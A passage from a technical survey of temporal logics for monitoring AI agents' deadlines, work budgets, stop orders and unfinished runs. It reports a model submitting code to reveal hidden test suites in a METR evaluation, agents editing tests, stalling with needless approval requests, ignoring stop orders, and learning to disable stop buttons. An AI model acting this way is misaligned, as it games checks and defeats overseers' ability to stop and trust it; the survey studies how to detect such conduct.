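The integral is 23, which is at most 25, so the formula is true. It makes no difference whether the agent counts as working at the instants 12 and 31, because a single instant adds nothing to an integral.

A budget does not require the agent to achieve anything. In the stop variant, the duration is 16.5 minutes and the formula is true although the tests never pass. An agent that never starts also satisfies it. The user therefore has to combine it with the deadline:

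□(assign → (◇[0,40] pass ∧ ∫^40 working ≤ 25))

The fixed window causes another problem. Suppose that the agent finishes the repair at minute 31, starts a second job at minute 33 and works on it until minute 40. The duration is now 30 minutes, so the formula is false, even though the repair took only 23. The user wants to count work only until the repair is complete, and no constant gives the length of that window. But the variables of MTL-∫ can stand for window lengths. With *complete* defined as "true S pass", the formula

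□(assign → ∀x (25 < ∫^x working → 0 < ∫^x complete))

requires that, in any window long enough to contain more than 25 minutes of work, the repair was already complete for part of the time. With the second job, the agent's total passes 25 minutes at minute 35. The repair has been complete since minute 31, so the formula is true. If the agent had instead worked for 26 minutes before the tests passed, a window ending during the 26th minute would refute the formula.

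An always-on agent needs a recurring limit. The formula □(∫^60 working ≤ 45) allows at most 45 minutes of work in any 60-minute window, including windows that don't begin on the hour. An agent therefore cannot work for the last 45 minutes of one hour and the first 45 of the next.

Duration terms also settle how to count parallel calls. Pedro and colleagues use the rule

∫^η (φ ∨ ψ) = ∫^η φ + ∫^η ψ − ∫^η (φ ∧ ψ).

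If calls A and B run at the same time for three minutes, the duration of "A or B is in progress" is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 minutes, which matches the definition of working time. A user who pays for each call separately can instead limit ∫^40 A + ∫^40 B, which is 6 minutes here.

### RMTL-∫, a restricted version

No algorithm can decide in general whether some trace satisfies an MTL-∫ formula. The logic inherits one cause from MTL, whose satisfiability problem is already undecidable under continuous semantics. Pedro and colleagues give another, which is that the functions and relations in MTL-∫ can be anything at all. A user might include a relation R that is itself undecidable, and then no algorithm could evaluate even R(3, 5) reliably. Their restricted fragment, RMTL-∫, removes both causes:

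| Restriction | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Every temporal operator has a finite time limit | Formulas cannot contain an unlimited "always" |
| < is the only relation | The budget becomes ¬(25 < ∫^40 working) |
| + and × are the only functions, and constants are fractions | An algorithm can eliminate the quantifiers over numbers |
| A trace is a sequence of intervals, with one proposition for each | Every duration is a sum of interval lengths |

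The third restriction relies on a theorem by Tarski. Any statement about real numbers built from +, × and < has an equivalent without quantifiers, and an algorithm can find it. For example, a user might allow an agent up to five minutes of overtime:

∃x (0 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 5 ∧ ∫^40 working ≤ 25 + x)

Eliminating x leaves ∫^40 working ≤ 30, which a monitor can check directly. The restriction to real numbers matters because no algorithm can eliminate variables this way from statements about whole numbers that use addition and multiplication.

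The fourth restriction replaces arbitrary functions of time with the kind of record in the "State from then on" column of the repair job: *working* during [0,12), *waiting* during [12,20), *working* during [20,31) and *complete* from then on. Pedro and colleagues argue that digital systems need nothing more general. The restriction also ensures that the integral always exists, which MTL-∫ does not guarantee. For example, a state that held at exactly the rational instants would have no Riemann integral, although no agent could produce such a state.

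This format is awkward for agents in some ways. Every interval has a positive length, so an instantaneous event such as *assign* must either become a short state or mark the point at which evaluation starts. Each interval also has only one proposition, so "working while a stop order is in force" needs its own proposition.

The paper's brief argument for decidability rests on Tarski's theorem and on the assumption that a program can compute the truth of sentences containing only constants. Matos, Leucker and colleagues (2020) took a more practical approach and translated the satisfiability question into input for SMT solvers, programs that search for values meeting a set of logical and arithmetical constraints. With such a translation, a user could check before a run whether any run could meet a given combination of deadline, budget and rest rule.

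### Processor budgets

RMTL-∫ was designed for hard real-time systems, in which a late result counts as a failure. Engineers calculate in advance whether all the tasks on a processor will meet their deadlines, assuming a worst-case running time for each task. Pedro and colleagues note that this worst case is difficult to calculate rigorously. If the estimate is too low, the deadlines are no longer guaranteed, so a monitor that measures the actual running time is a useful safeguard.

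Their example is a group of tasks with a processor budget of β units of time, which the system renews every t units. The requirement amounts to

□(renew → ∫^t running ≤ β)

where *running* is true while any task in the group is using the processor. This is the repair agent's budget in another setting, with *renew* in place of *assign*. (The paper puts no time limit on the □, although its fragment permits only operators with one, so a user would have to insert a limit as long as the run.)

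A larger example has two groups, each with a weight that describes how its tasks can be compressed when the system is overloaded. If the groups' running times are a and b, the rule limits the weighted sum c₀a + c₁b, where the weights are unknown but must add up to 1. Eliminating c₀ before the run leaves an inequality with c₁ as the only unknown weight, so the monitor only has to insert the measured times. With a limit of 10, a = 14 and b = 6, for example, c₁ must be more than one half. Two agents that share a compute allowance would pose the same problem.

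*Runtime verification of autopilot systems using a fragment of MTL-∫* (2018) applies the approach to flight software. According to the paper, development tools for embedded systems don't support checking properties that depend on counting time. It presents a framework in which developers specify duration properties in a fragment of MTL-∫ and check them while the system runs.

### Counting time steps in CT-STL

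Signal temporal logic (STL) resembles MTL, but its basic statements compare measured quantities with thresholds, as in "the voltage is at least 1.7". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add an operator for accumulated time to STL in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (CT-STL). Time advances in equal steps, and C_I^τ φ is true if φ holds at τ or more of the steps in the interval I. The operator sets only a minimum, so an upper limit on how long φ holds has to be written as a lower limit on how long ¬φ holds.

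With steps of one minute, numbered 0 to 39, the agent's budget of 25 minutes in 40 becomes "at least 15 steps without work":

C_[0,39]^15 ¬working

The agent works during steps 0 to 11 and 20 to 30, which makes 23 steps. The other 17 satisfy the formula. Writing the interval as [0,40] would be a mistake, because it contains 41 steps and the formula would then allow 26 minutes of work. Chen and colleagues make this mistake in an example that checks a minute of voltage readings taken every 0.1 milliseconds. Their interval, [0,600000], has 600,001 steps, so the formula allows 17 high readings when the limit is 16.

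Counting steps also misses whatever happens between them. In the stop variant the agent works for 16.5 minutes, but counting in one-minute steps gives 17. The error is larger for an agent that works from second 10 to second 50 of every minute. Over 40 minutes it works for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which breaks the budget, yet a monitor that samples only the start of each minute counts no work. Logs of calls already contain exact start and end times, so a user has little reason to sample them. The step-based definition fits well for quantities that a system already measures at regular intervals, such as memory use.

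Chen and colleagues tested the logic on two simulated systems. The first was a microgrid, a small local power network. In any one-minute window, an IEEE standard allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its normal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds and 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds. The voltage must never exceed twice the peak. In a trace with two short circuits, the monitor found a violation after 0.072 seconds. In a trace without a fault, it could confirm compliance only near the end of the minute, because until then a few milliseconds of high voltage would still have broken the rule.

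The second system was an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and supplies insulin. One of its rules allows glucose above 180 mg/dL for no more than a quarter of the day, or 360 minutes. A simulated patient had three high episodes of 170, 130 and 80 minutes, for a total of 380 minutes. The monitor reported the violation at about 20:55, during the third episode. A rule that limited each episode to 360 minutes would not have been violated.

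As well as a true-or-false verdict, CT-STL computes a margin, called robustness, which measures how far the readings could change without altering the verdict. For C_I^τ φ, it is the τ-th largest of the margins at the individual steps. Suppose x must exceed 1 for at least four of seven steps, and the readings are 2, 3, 4, 7, 10, 0 and 5. The margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The fourth largest is 3, so the requirement still holds if every reading changes by less than 3. (The paper gives 4, which is the third largest.) Because this margin is in the units of the reading, it does not show that the repair agent had two minutes of its budget left. Subtracting the duration term of MTL-∫ from 25 does show this.

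The paper also claims that STL cannot express cumulative time, and that its authors know of no other temporal logic that can. However, the Duration Calculus and MTL-∫ can both express it, and so can STL under the paper's own definitions. Since time advances in steps, an STL formula can refer to each step by its number, and "φ holds for at least two of three steps" means that φ holds at the first and second, or the first and third, or the second and third. The new operator makes such formulas shorter. Written out in this way, the agent's budget would need a case for every choice of 15 idle steps out of 40, or about 40 billion cases.

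### Choosing a logic for an instruction

Some instructions compare one duration with another. "Spend at least as long testing as editing" is ∫^40 editing ≤ ∫^40 testing in MTL-∫, and the Duration Calculus can express it just as easily. CT-STL can compare an accumulated time only with a constant, so the user would have to list the possible values one by one.

The Duration Calculus suits requirements on every stretch of a run because its formulas describe intervals. MTL-∫ can also state the gas burner's requirement, but it needs a quantifier over window lengths: □∀x (60 ≤ x → 20∫^x leak ≤ x). Its advantage is that it combines durations with deadlines tied to particular events, which most instructions to agents need.

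CT-STL is the natural choice for requirements on measured quantities, such as "keep memory use below 90% for at least 55 minutes of every hour". To use the other logics, one would first have to turn each reading into a true-or-false proposition, which would discard information about how close the agent came to the limit.

None of the duration logics has MFOTL's variables for tasks and files. The variables of MTL-∫ stand for numbers such as window lengths, and its propositions take no arguments. A budget of 25 minutes for each task,

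□ ∀k (assign(k) → ∫^40 working(k) ≤ 25),

needs both kinds of expression at once. Separate propositions for each task solve this only if the user knows the tasks in advance. If the agent creates its own subtasks during the run, the simplest solution is again to have the logging software keep a total for each task and to let an MFOTL formula check the totals.

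## Completion, interruption and resumption as formulas

The deadline and budget formulas both treat *pass* as the end of the job and assume that the user does not intervene before then. In practice, agents sometimes report success too early, repairs later fail, and users pause agents, stop them or give them other work.

### Three definitions of completion

A repair can count as complete when the agent reports it done, when a check confirms it, or when it still holds some time later.

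The first definition relies on the agent's own judgement, and some agent programming languages build this in. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, presents one such language, GOAL, in which an agent cannot have a goal that it believes it has already achieved. An agent that wrongly believes the tests pass therefore no longer has the goal of making them pass.

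The third definition is useful when a success may not last. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, describe a robotic helicopter that picks up boxes with an electromagnet. The magnet may grip a box for a moment and then lose it, so they check each pickup with

◇[0,5000] □[0,1000] attached

Within 5,000 milliseconds, the box must be attached and then stay attached for at least 1,000.

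For the repair job, □[0,30] ¬fail would be too weak a test of whether the result lasts, because it is true if nobody runs the tests again. The formula also has to require a later pass. Suppose that a server reruns the tests every 15 minutes from minute 45, and that the job goes like this:

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 | The agent reports that the repair is done |
| 31 | The tests pass |
| 45 | The server's rerun fails |
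| 52 | The agent changes the code again and the tests pass |
| 60, 75, 90 | The server's reruns pass |

With *claim* for the agent's report, the three definitions give three completion times:

| Definition | Formula for "complete" | First true at | □(assign → ◇[0,40] complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | claim | 28 | True |
| Confirmed | pass | 31 | True |
| Lasting | pass ∧ □[0,30] ¬fail ∧ ◇[30,45] pass | 52 | False |

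With a deadline of 30 minutes, only the first definition would make the formula true. The third definition is the most demanding, but it delays the verdict. Even if every rerun had passed, the monitor could not have confirmed the repair at minute 31 until the rerun at minute 75.

Formulas of this kind are easy to get wrong. If *exec* is true while an action is in progress, *exec* U (¬*exec* ∧ φ) expresses that an effect φ holds when the action ends. Doherty and colleagues offer *exec* U (φ U ¬*exec*) as another way to express this, but the two formulas are not equivalent. Their *until* allows the right-hand side to hold immediately, so φ U ¬*exec* is true at the moment the action ends, whatever φ is. Every action that ends therefore satisfies the second formula, even if it achieved nothing.

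A confirmed result can also come from a forbidden shortcut. The formula

□(assign → (¬edit-tests U[0,40] pass))

rules out a pass that the agent obtained by editing the tests, but only that shortcut.

An evaluation by METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, shows how much the treatment of shortcuts can matter. METR measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a human would need. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it does not measure how long the model runs. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In some submissions, for example, the model included code designed to reveal a hidden test suite. The estimate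 depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in each row. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

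### Pause, replacement and abort

An interruption is a *pause* if the agent keeps the task and may resume it later. It is a *replacement* if the user gives the agent another task instead, and an *abort* if work on the task ends for good. The stop variant fits all three, because the trace shows only that the user ordered a stop at minute 24 and that work ended at minute 24.5. A monitor can tell them apart only if the log records what kind of order the user gave.

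Researchers in agent programming have worked out these distinctions for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* describes a goal's possible states and the operations that drop, abort, suspend and resume it. Yorke-Smith, Harland and colleagues extend the treatment to plans and demonstrate it on a document workflow.

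In *Actions with Durations and Failures in BDI Languages*, Dennis and Fisher use this life cycle for robots and spacecraft. A goal is *pending* while the agent considers whether to pursue it, *active* while the agent chooses or carries out a plan, *suspended* while the plan is on hold, and *aborting* while the agent ends it. A fifth state, *monitoring*, is for goals that keep some condition true. In these terms, a pause moves a goal from active to suspended, and a resumption moves it back. A replacement suspends or drops one goal and activates another.

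An agent can be working while its goal is suspended. In Dennis and Fisher's system, a goal is also suspended while the agent waits for one of its own actions to finish, such as a spacecraft's flight to an asteroid. A coding agent built this way would suspend its goal during every tool call, even though tool calls count as work. A monitor that treated all suspended time as a pause would miss most of the agent's working time.

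Dennis and Fisher also distinguish aborting an action from aborting a goal. If their wheeled robot drifts away from its target, the agent stops the motors and makes a new plan to reach the same target. Similarly, a user who cancels a frozen test run may still want the repair. The log therefore has to record whether a stop order applies to one call or to the whole task.

Replacement matters most when others depend on the task. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, built software that alerts a human controller to problems in teams of soldiers, vehicles and robots. The problems they list include a team member who is late, an action that did not have the expected effect, and a team member who has retracted a commitment. A late task may only need more time, but after a retraction the controller has to reassign it. If a monitor reported every replaced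 task as a missed deadline, the controller could not tell which response was needed.

### Stop within a minute and stay stopped

The rule "stop within one minute and stay stopped until resumed" might seem to be

□(stop → ◇[0,1] end)

but this formula is both too strict and too lenient. If the order had arrived at minute 15 of the repair job, while the agent was waiting for approval, no *end* would have followed within a minute, and the formula would be false although the agent was already idle. On the other hand, an agent that ends one call and immediately begins another satisfies it.

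A better formula uses the lasting state *working*, defined earlier as ¬end S start, and a weak version of until. φ W ψ abbreviates (φ U ψ) ∨ □φ, so it does not require ψ ever to occur. The rule becomes

□(stop → ◇[0,1] (¬working W resume))

Within a minute of the order to stop, the agent must stop working and do no more work until the user resumes the task. If the user never resumes it, the agent must never work again. The formula needs continuous semantics, because an agent can be working at moments when the log has no entry.

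In the stop variant, the order comes at minute 24 and the last call ends at 24.5. The agent does no work after that, so the formula is true. If the agent had started another call at minute 30 without a *resume*, the formula would be false, because any idle period that started between minutes 24 and 25 would have ended too soon.

The *resume* event must come from the user and refer to the stop. Suppose the agent had asked for a second approval at minute 23, and a colleague who didn't know about the stop granted it at minute 26. If the formula accepted *approve* in place of *resume*, the agent could go back to work against the user's order.

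A replacement also requires the formula to name the task. Otherwise the agent would break the rule as soon as it began the new one. In MFOTL, the logic with variables for data, the rule is

□ ∀x ∀y (replace(x, y) → ◇[0,1] (¬working(x) W resume(x)))

which stops work on the old task x and leaves the agent free to work on the new task y.

The definition of "stopped" depends on the system. Doherty and colleagues' helicopter responds to a detected failure by cancelling its plan, braking if necessary and hovering. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot hover and would have to circle. A coding agent may need to release locked files or undo a half-finished change, and the user has to decide whether these cleanup calls count as work. Stopping can also fail. Dennis and Fisher give the robot's abort command its own limit of 0.5 seconds, and the abort has failed if the motors are still running after that.

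Some agents' design prevents them from obeying the rule. For example, an agent that reads messages only between tool calls cannot respond to a stop within one minute if a call lasts ten minutes. *Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar restriction in a small simulation, in which an agent patrolled checkpoints and had to respond to alarms. The agent dealt with 90.9% of the alarms when it could interrupt a routine at any moment, but only 51.5% when it had to finish the routine first. The software around a real agent can solve the problem by cancelling the tool call.

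The stop rule is true of the original repair job too, but only because nobody ordered a stop. Such a formula is *vacuously* true because the condition to the left of the arrow never arose. If the rule held in 1,000 runs and none contained a stop order, the runs provide no evidence that the agent would obey one. A monitor should therefore also count the runs in which ◇stop is true.

A rule that is vacuously true can hide a real failure. Doherty and colleagues consider a rule that a helicopter carrying a box above 7 metres must hold the box until the helicopter descends to 4 metres. If the helicopter drops the box at 5 metres on the way up, the rule is never triggered, so the monitor reports no failure. Their better version applies from the pickup action, at any altitude, and requires the box to stay attached until the helicopter begins the release action.

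### Deadlines during a pause

The ordinary deadline formula, □(assign → ◇[0,40] pass), measures elapsed time, so it runs through any pause. If the user wants a pause to suspend the deadline, the formula must count only the minutes outside pauses. With *paused* defined as ¬resume S stop, a duration term can do this:

□(assign → ∀x (40 < ∫^x ¬paused → 0 < ∫^x complete))

As before, *complete* means that the tests have passed at some point. The formula requires the repair to be complete during at least part of every window after the assignment that contains more than 40 unpaused minutes.

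Suppose the user stops the agent at minute 24 and resumes it at minute 44, and the tests pass at minute 51. The 20-minute pause moves the suspended deadline from minute 40 to minute 60. The agent meets that deadline, having used 31 unpaused minutes, but misses the ordinary deadline by 11 minutes. The table compares this run with three others, including one in which the agent ignores the stop order.

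| Run | Stop rule | Deadline runs through pauses | Pauses suspend deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stop, tests pass at 31 | True | True | True |
| Stop at 24, resume at 44, tests pass at 51 | True | False | True |
| Stop at 24, never resumed (the stop variant) | True | False | True |
| Stop at 24, agent keeps working, tests pass at 31 | False | True | True |

The user must also decide which pauses suspend the deadline. In the table, only a stop order does, so the eight-minute wait for approval counts toward the agent's time limit. This is unfair if the user takes half an hour to reply. But if requests for approval also suspended the deadline, an agent running late could gain time by asking an unnecessary question. One compromise is to suspend the deadline only for approvals that the user's own rules require.

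### Stopped at minute 24, due at minute 40

In the stop variant, the agent obeys the order and the tests have still not passed at minute 40. The user did not specify in the instruction whether this is a missed deadline, so a monitor could count it as failed, successful or excused.

The ordinary deadline formula gives *failure*. This is correct in that the user did not get a working repair by minute 40, but it penalizes the agent for obeying the stop order. Once the agent has stopped, it can meet the deadline only if the user resumes it in time. On this formula alone, the run in which the agent ignores the stop order scores better than the run in which it obeys.

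To count the run as a *success*, the formula can let a stop order fulfil the deadline:

□(assign → ◇[0,40] (pass ∨ stop))

This no longer penalises the agent for obeying. But an agent that had done nothing for 24 minutes would also succeed, and stopping an agent more often would raise its success rate. The stop also cancels the deadline permanently, so if the user resumes the job at minute 26, the agent has no time limit. The suspended deadline handles a resumption correctly, but it is also true of the stop variant, because the agent's last 16 minutes never start.

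To *excuse* the run, one might apply the deadline only if no stop order arrives:

□((assign ∧ □[0,40] ¬stop) → ◇[0,40] pass)

This formula is equivalent to the previous one. If the condition on the left fails because a stop arrived, the whole implication is true, just as if the stop had fulfilled the deadline. A formula with only two truth values cannot distinguish a success from an excuse, so the monitor needs three outcomes, which it can define by evaluating two formulas at the time of the assignment:

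| Outcome | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Met | ¬stop U[0,40] pass | The tests pass in time, with no earlier stop order |
| Excused | Not met, and ¬pass U[0,40] stop | A stop order comes in time, before any pass |
| Missed | Neither | Neither a pass nor a stop order comes by minute 40 |

The stop variant is now excused. The run in which the agent ignores the stop order and passes the tests at minute 31 is also excused, so it no longer counts as meeting the deadline, and the stop rule records the disobedience as a violation. Of the three schemes, this one is best for a job that the user never resumes. For a resumed job, the suspended deadline should apply instead.

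Excused runs still complicate the statistics. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, an agent finishes 60 on time and 10 late, and users stop the other 30. Its success rate is 60% if stopped jobs count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. If they are excused and left out of the total, it is 60 out of 70, or 86%. This last figure may overstate the agent's performance, because users are more likely to stop jobs that are going badly. METR had a related problem when it discarded cheating attempts and lost its data on several long tasks.

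Some stopped jobs would have missed the deadline anyway. Wilkins and colleagues describe alerts for a robot that falls further and further behind schedule, which let a monitor predict a missed deadline. A similar prediction made when an agent is stopped could separate agents that were on course to meet the deadline from those that were not. But it would be an estimate of what the agent would have done, which no formula can determine from the trace.

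### Timed goals as training objectives

Besides using a formula to judge runs, a developer can use it as a training objective by rewarding an agent for runs that satisfy it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines the optimal agent for a goal as the one that maximises the probability of satisfying the goal's formula. The goals in that paper are untimed and built from "now", "next" and "eventually".

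In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward, to train agents on timed goals written as MITL formulas. They translate each formula into an automaton that tracks the agent's run and the elapsed time. If the agent meets the time limits, it receives a reward of 100. If it breaks one, the automaton enters a state it can never leave, and the agent can earn no further reward.

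In one simulation, the agent had to visit cell *a* of a 10 × 10 grid between steps 10 and 15, and cell *b* between steps 25 and 30. It sometimes moved sideways instead of in the direction it chose, and it saw its true position only 90% of the time. The trained agent succeeded in about 90% of trials. The paper claims that every run of the trained agent satisfies the formula "by construction", but the failed trials contradict this.

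The reward also differs from the formula that Wang and colleagues give, □◇[10,15] a ∧ □◇[25,30] b. Under the paper's definition, this formula requires a visit to *a* between 10 and 15 steps after *every* step, not only after the first. An agent that visits *a* once, at step 12, and *b* once, at step 27, earns the full reward but violates the formula, so a monitor using the formula would reject runs that were rewarded in training. The mismatch arises because the automaton measures every interval from the start of the run with a single clock, a limitation that Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

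A loophole in a formula matters more when the formula is used to train agents than when it is used to judge them. A monitor that checks only the 25-minute budget will wrongly pass the occasional agent that never starts work. If training rewarded agents only for meeting the budget, doing nothing would earn the same reward as a careful repair and take less effort, so agents could learn to do nothing.

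Training must also count time the same way the deadline does. In another of Li and colleagues' simulations, an agent chose how long to think before acting on a task with a deadline, and longer thinking gave more accurate results. An agent trained in a version where thinking took no time learned to choose the slowest setting in 93.6% of runs. When thinking did take time, that agent ran past the deadline in 79.0% of runs. An agent trained with realistic timing never missed the deadline.

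The score for an interrupted run can give an agent a reason to avoid interruptions or to seek them. Suppose an agent earns 100 for finishing on time and has a 70% chance of doing so, so its expected reward is 70. If a stopped run scores 0, the agent gains by preventing the stop, and if it scores 100, the agent gains by provoking one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes both incentives and asks for agents that neither seek nor avoid interruption. In one of its test environments, the agent earns the most reward by pressing a button that disables the interruption. *Parenting* (2019) notes that an agent rewarded simply for speed learns to press such a button. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent that was never interrupted during training did not learn to disable its stop button, because it had never lost reward that way. *AI Safety Gridworlds* excuses interrupted runs when measuring performance,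 which makes the measurement neutral, but the agent still learns from whatever reward it receives in training. The learning method also matters. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports Orseau and Armstrong's definition of a safely interruptible agent as one that learns, despite interruptions, to act as would be best if there were no more of them. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, meets this definition if the agent explores enough.

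## Verdicts on an unfinished run and how monitors compute them

Most of the verdicts so far came from complete traces, but a user who wants to help or stop an agent needs a verdict while the agent is still working. For now, we assume the trace contains every event up to the present with its correct time, so only the future is unknown.

### Three verdicts

At minute 12 of the repair job, the tests have not yet passed. They may or may not pass by minute 40. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, define the verdict at such a moment by considering every way in which the run could continue:

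| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | Every continuation satisfies the formula |
| Violated | No continuation satisfies the formula |
| Undetermined | Some continuations satisfy the formula and others do not |

This definition meets two requirements. *Impartiality* forbids a final verdict, "satisfied" or "violated", that a later event could overturn. *Anticipation* requires the final verdict as soon as the trace justifies it. A monitor that always outputs "undetermined" is impartial but fails anticipation. If a monitor instead outputs "violated" until the tests pass, it is not impartial, because its verdict changes at minute 31.

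Anticipation is difficult when rules interact. Suppose the user also tells the agent to wait more than five minutes after a failed test run before running the tests again, so that no pass can follow a failure within five minutes:

◇[0,40] pass ∧ □(fail → □[0,5] ¬pass)

If the tests fail at minute 37, the agent can no longer obey both rules, because the next permitted pass comes after minute 42. An anticipating monitor reports the violation at minute 37. Two separate monitors, one for each rule, would report nothing until after minute 40. To find the conflict early, a monitor has to solve the satisfiability problem for the whole formula, which is possible for MITL but not for all of MTL.

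A user may also close the session at any moment, making the trace so far the whole trace. For such runs, *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) splits "undetermined" into two verdicts. If a continuation could still change the result, a formula is *currently satisfied* when it would be true if the trace ended now, and *currently violated* when it would be false. At minute 12 of the repair job, the deadline is currently violated and the budget is currently satisfied.

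### Silence until minute 40

To report a missed deadline, a monitor needs evidence that minute 40 has passed, and in the stop variant the trace has no entry after minute 24.5 to supply it. Grosen and colleagues therefore give the monitor a pair of inputs, the trace so far and the current time. As time passes without an event, fewer continuations remain possible, and the verdict can change:

| Current minute | ◇[0,40] pass | ∫^40 working ≤ 25 |
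|---|---|---|
| 24.5 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 31.5 | Undetermined | Satisfied |
| 40 | Undetermined | Satisfied |
| 40.1 | Violated | Satisfied |

From minute 31.5, the agent can no longer exceed its 25-minute budget. It has worked for 16.5 minutes by then, and only 8.5 minutes of the window remain. The deadline is still undetermined at minute 40 because a pass at that instant would count.

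Time passing without events can confirm a rule as well as refute it. One of Grosen and colleagues' examples requires an *a* within 10 time units and no *b* in the first 20. After an *a* at time 3 and a *c* at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is "undetermined" because a *b* could still occur in the first 20 time units. With no further events, the verdict at time 22 is "satisfied".

### Nothing is observed after an hour

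A monitor's verdict also depends on which continuations it considers possible. Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues illustrate this in *Monitoring Timed Properties (Revisited)* with the property "nothing should be observed after an hour". They judge infinite traces, in which events never stop, and assume time divergence, meaning that the times in each trace grow without bound. Some event must therefore occur after the hour, so no trace satisfies the property and the correct verdict is "violated" before anything has happened.

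If time did not have to diverge, all the events could fall within the first hour, and the monitor would have to return "undetermined" until the hour was over. Assuming that time diverges also makes some properties true from the start. For example, "the system will continue past 20 time units" holds on every trace in which time diverges, but a monitor that allows for other traces cannot return "true" after an event at time 10.

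To rule out the impossible continuations, Grosen and colleagues combine the automaton for the property with a second one that accepts exactly the traces in which time diverges. The second automaton has one clock and accepts a trace only if the clock reaches 1 (or any other fixed positive number) infinitely often, resetting to 0 each time. The combined automaton is larger than the original. For example, a two-location automaton for a deadline rule grows to eight locations and 23 transitions.

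For an agent, the assumption that events never stop needs more care than the assumption that time diverges. A repair job ends, and its log may contain nothing after an hour. A user whose rule requires this would be surprised to see a violation at minute 0. The logging software can instead write a *tick* every minute, whatever the agent does, and the rule can become "nothing but ticks after an hour". Some infinite traces satisfy this rule, and the ticks also give the monitor the current time.

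### Which formulas are worth monitoring

Some formulas never produce a final verdict. Grosen and colleagues give the example "every request is eventually granted". Whatever the trace so far, a later grant could fulfil every open request, or a new request could go unanswered forever. A user who sees "undetermined" cannot tell whether a verdict will ever come.

They call a property *weakly monitorable* if at least one finite trace leads to a final verdict, and *strongly monitorable* if every finite trace can still lead to one. The rule watch → □◇report, which requires infinitely many reports if the run begins with a request to keep watch, is only weakly monitorable. It is satisfied at once if the run begins with something else, but if the run begins with *watch*, no final verdict is possible and there is no reason to keep monitoring.

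*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of monitorability. A monitor for violations is sound if it reports a violation only on traces that violate the formula, and complete if it reports one, after a finite time, on every such trace. Soundness and completeness are defined the same way for monitors for satisfaction. A formula is monitorable if it has a sound and complete monitor of at least one kind.

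They also give a test that needs only the formula's syntax. An MTL formula has a sound and complete monitor for satisfaction if every until without a time limit lies inside an even number of negations. It has one for violations if every such until lies inside an odd number. How deeply the operators are nested makes no difference. To apply the test, one first writes □ and ◇ in terms of until. The deadline rule becomes

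¬(true U (assign ∧ ¬◇[0,40] pass))

The rule's only unlimited "until" operator is inside one negation, so a monitor can catch every violation. Without a deadline, the rule would have a second unlimited "until" inside two negations and would fail both tests.

| Formula | A final verdict is possible at the start | It remains possible whatever happens | Sound and complete monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
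| ◇[0,40] pass | Yes | Yes | For satisfaction and for violation |
| ◇pass | Yes | Yes | For satisfaction |
| □(assign → ◇[0,40] pass) | Yes | Yes | For violation |
| watch → □◇report | Yes | No | None |
| □(assign → ◇pass) | No | No | None |

Grosen and colleagues ask whether a program can compute such answers for properties written as timed automata. It can if the automaton is deterministic, meaning that each event at each time leads to only one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a trace if at least one sequence of choices succeeds.

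| Question | Deterministic automaton | Nondeterministic automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Is the property weakly or strongly monitorable? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can a final verdict come within n events? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Can the verdict "violated" come within n events? | Decidable | Decidable |
| How much time must pass before a final verdict? | Computable | Not computable |

In general, no program can compute the three verdicts from a nondeterministic timed automaton alone. Before the first event, the correct verdict is "satisfied" exactly when the automaton accepts every trace, and no algorithm can decide that for all nondeterministic timed automata. A second automaton for the negation of the property makes the verdicts computable. A property written in MITL always has one, since a program can negate the formula and translate the result. With both automata, the question about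 n events is also decidable, but Grosen and colleagues leave open whether strong monitorability is decidable. The repair job's deadline rule avoids these problems because it has a deterministic automaton.

The time bounds make "undetermined" more informative. Grosen and colleagues replace it with two numbers, the least time before the verdict could become "satisfied" and the least time before it could become "violated". Suppose that *b* must occur between times 20 and 40, and that the only event so far is an *a* at time 5.1. At least 14.9 time units must pass before satisfaction and at least 34.9 before a violation. (The example counts from time 0, although the paper's definition of until would count from the first event.) For the repair job, the same definition gives these waits in minutes:

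| Minute | Until deadline satisfied | Until deadline violated | Until budget satisfied | Until budget violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| 12 | 0 | 28 | 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 31 | Already satisfied | – | 7 | 2 |

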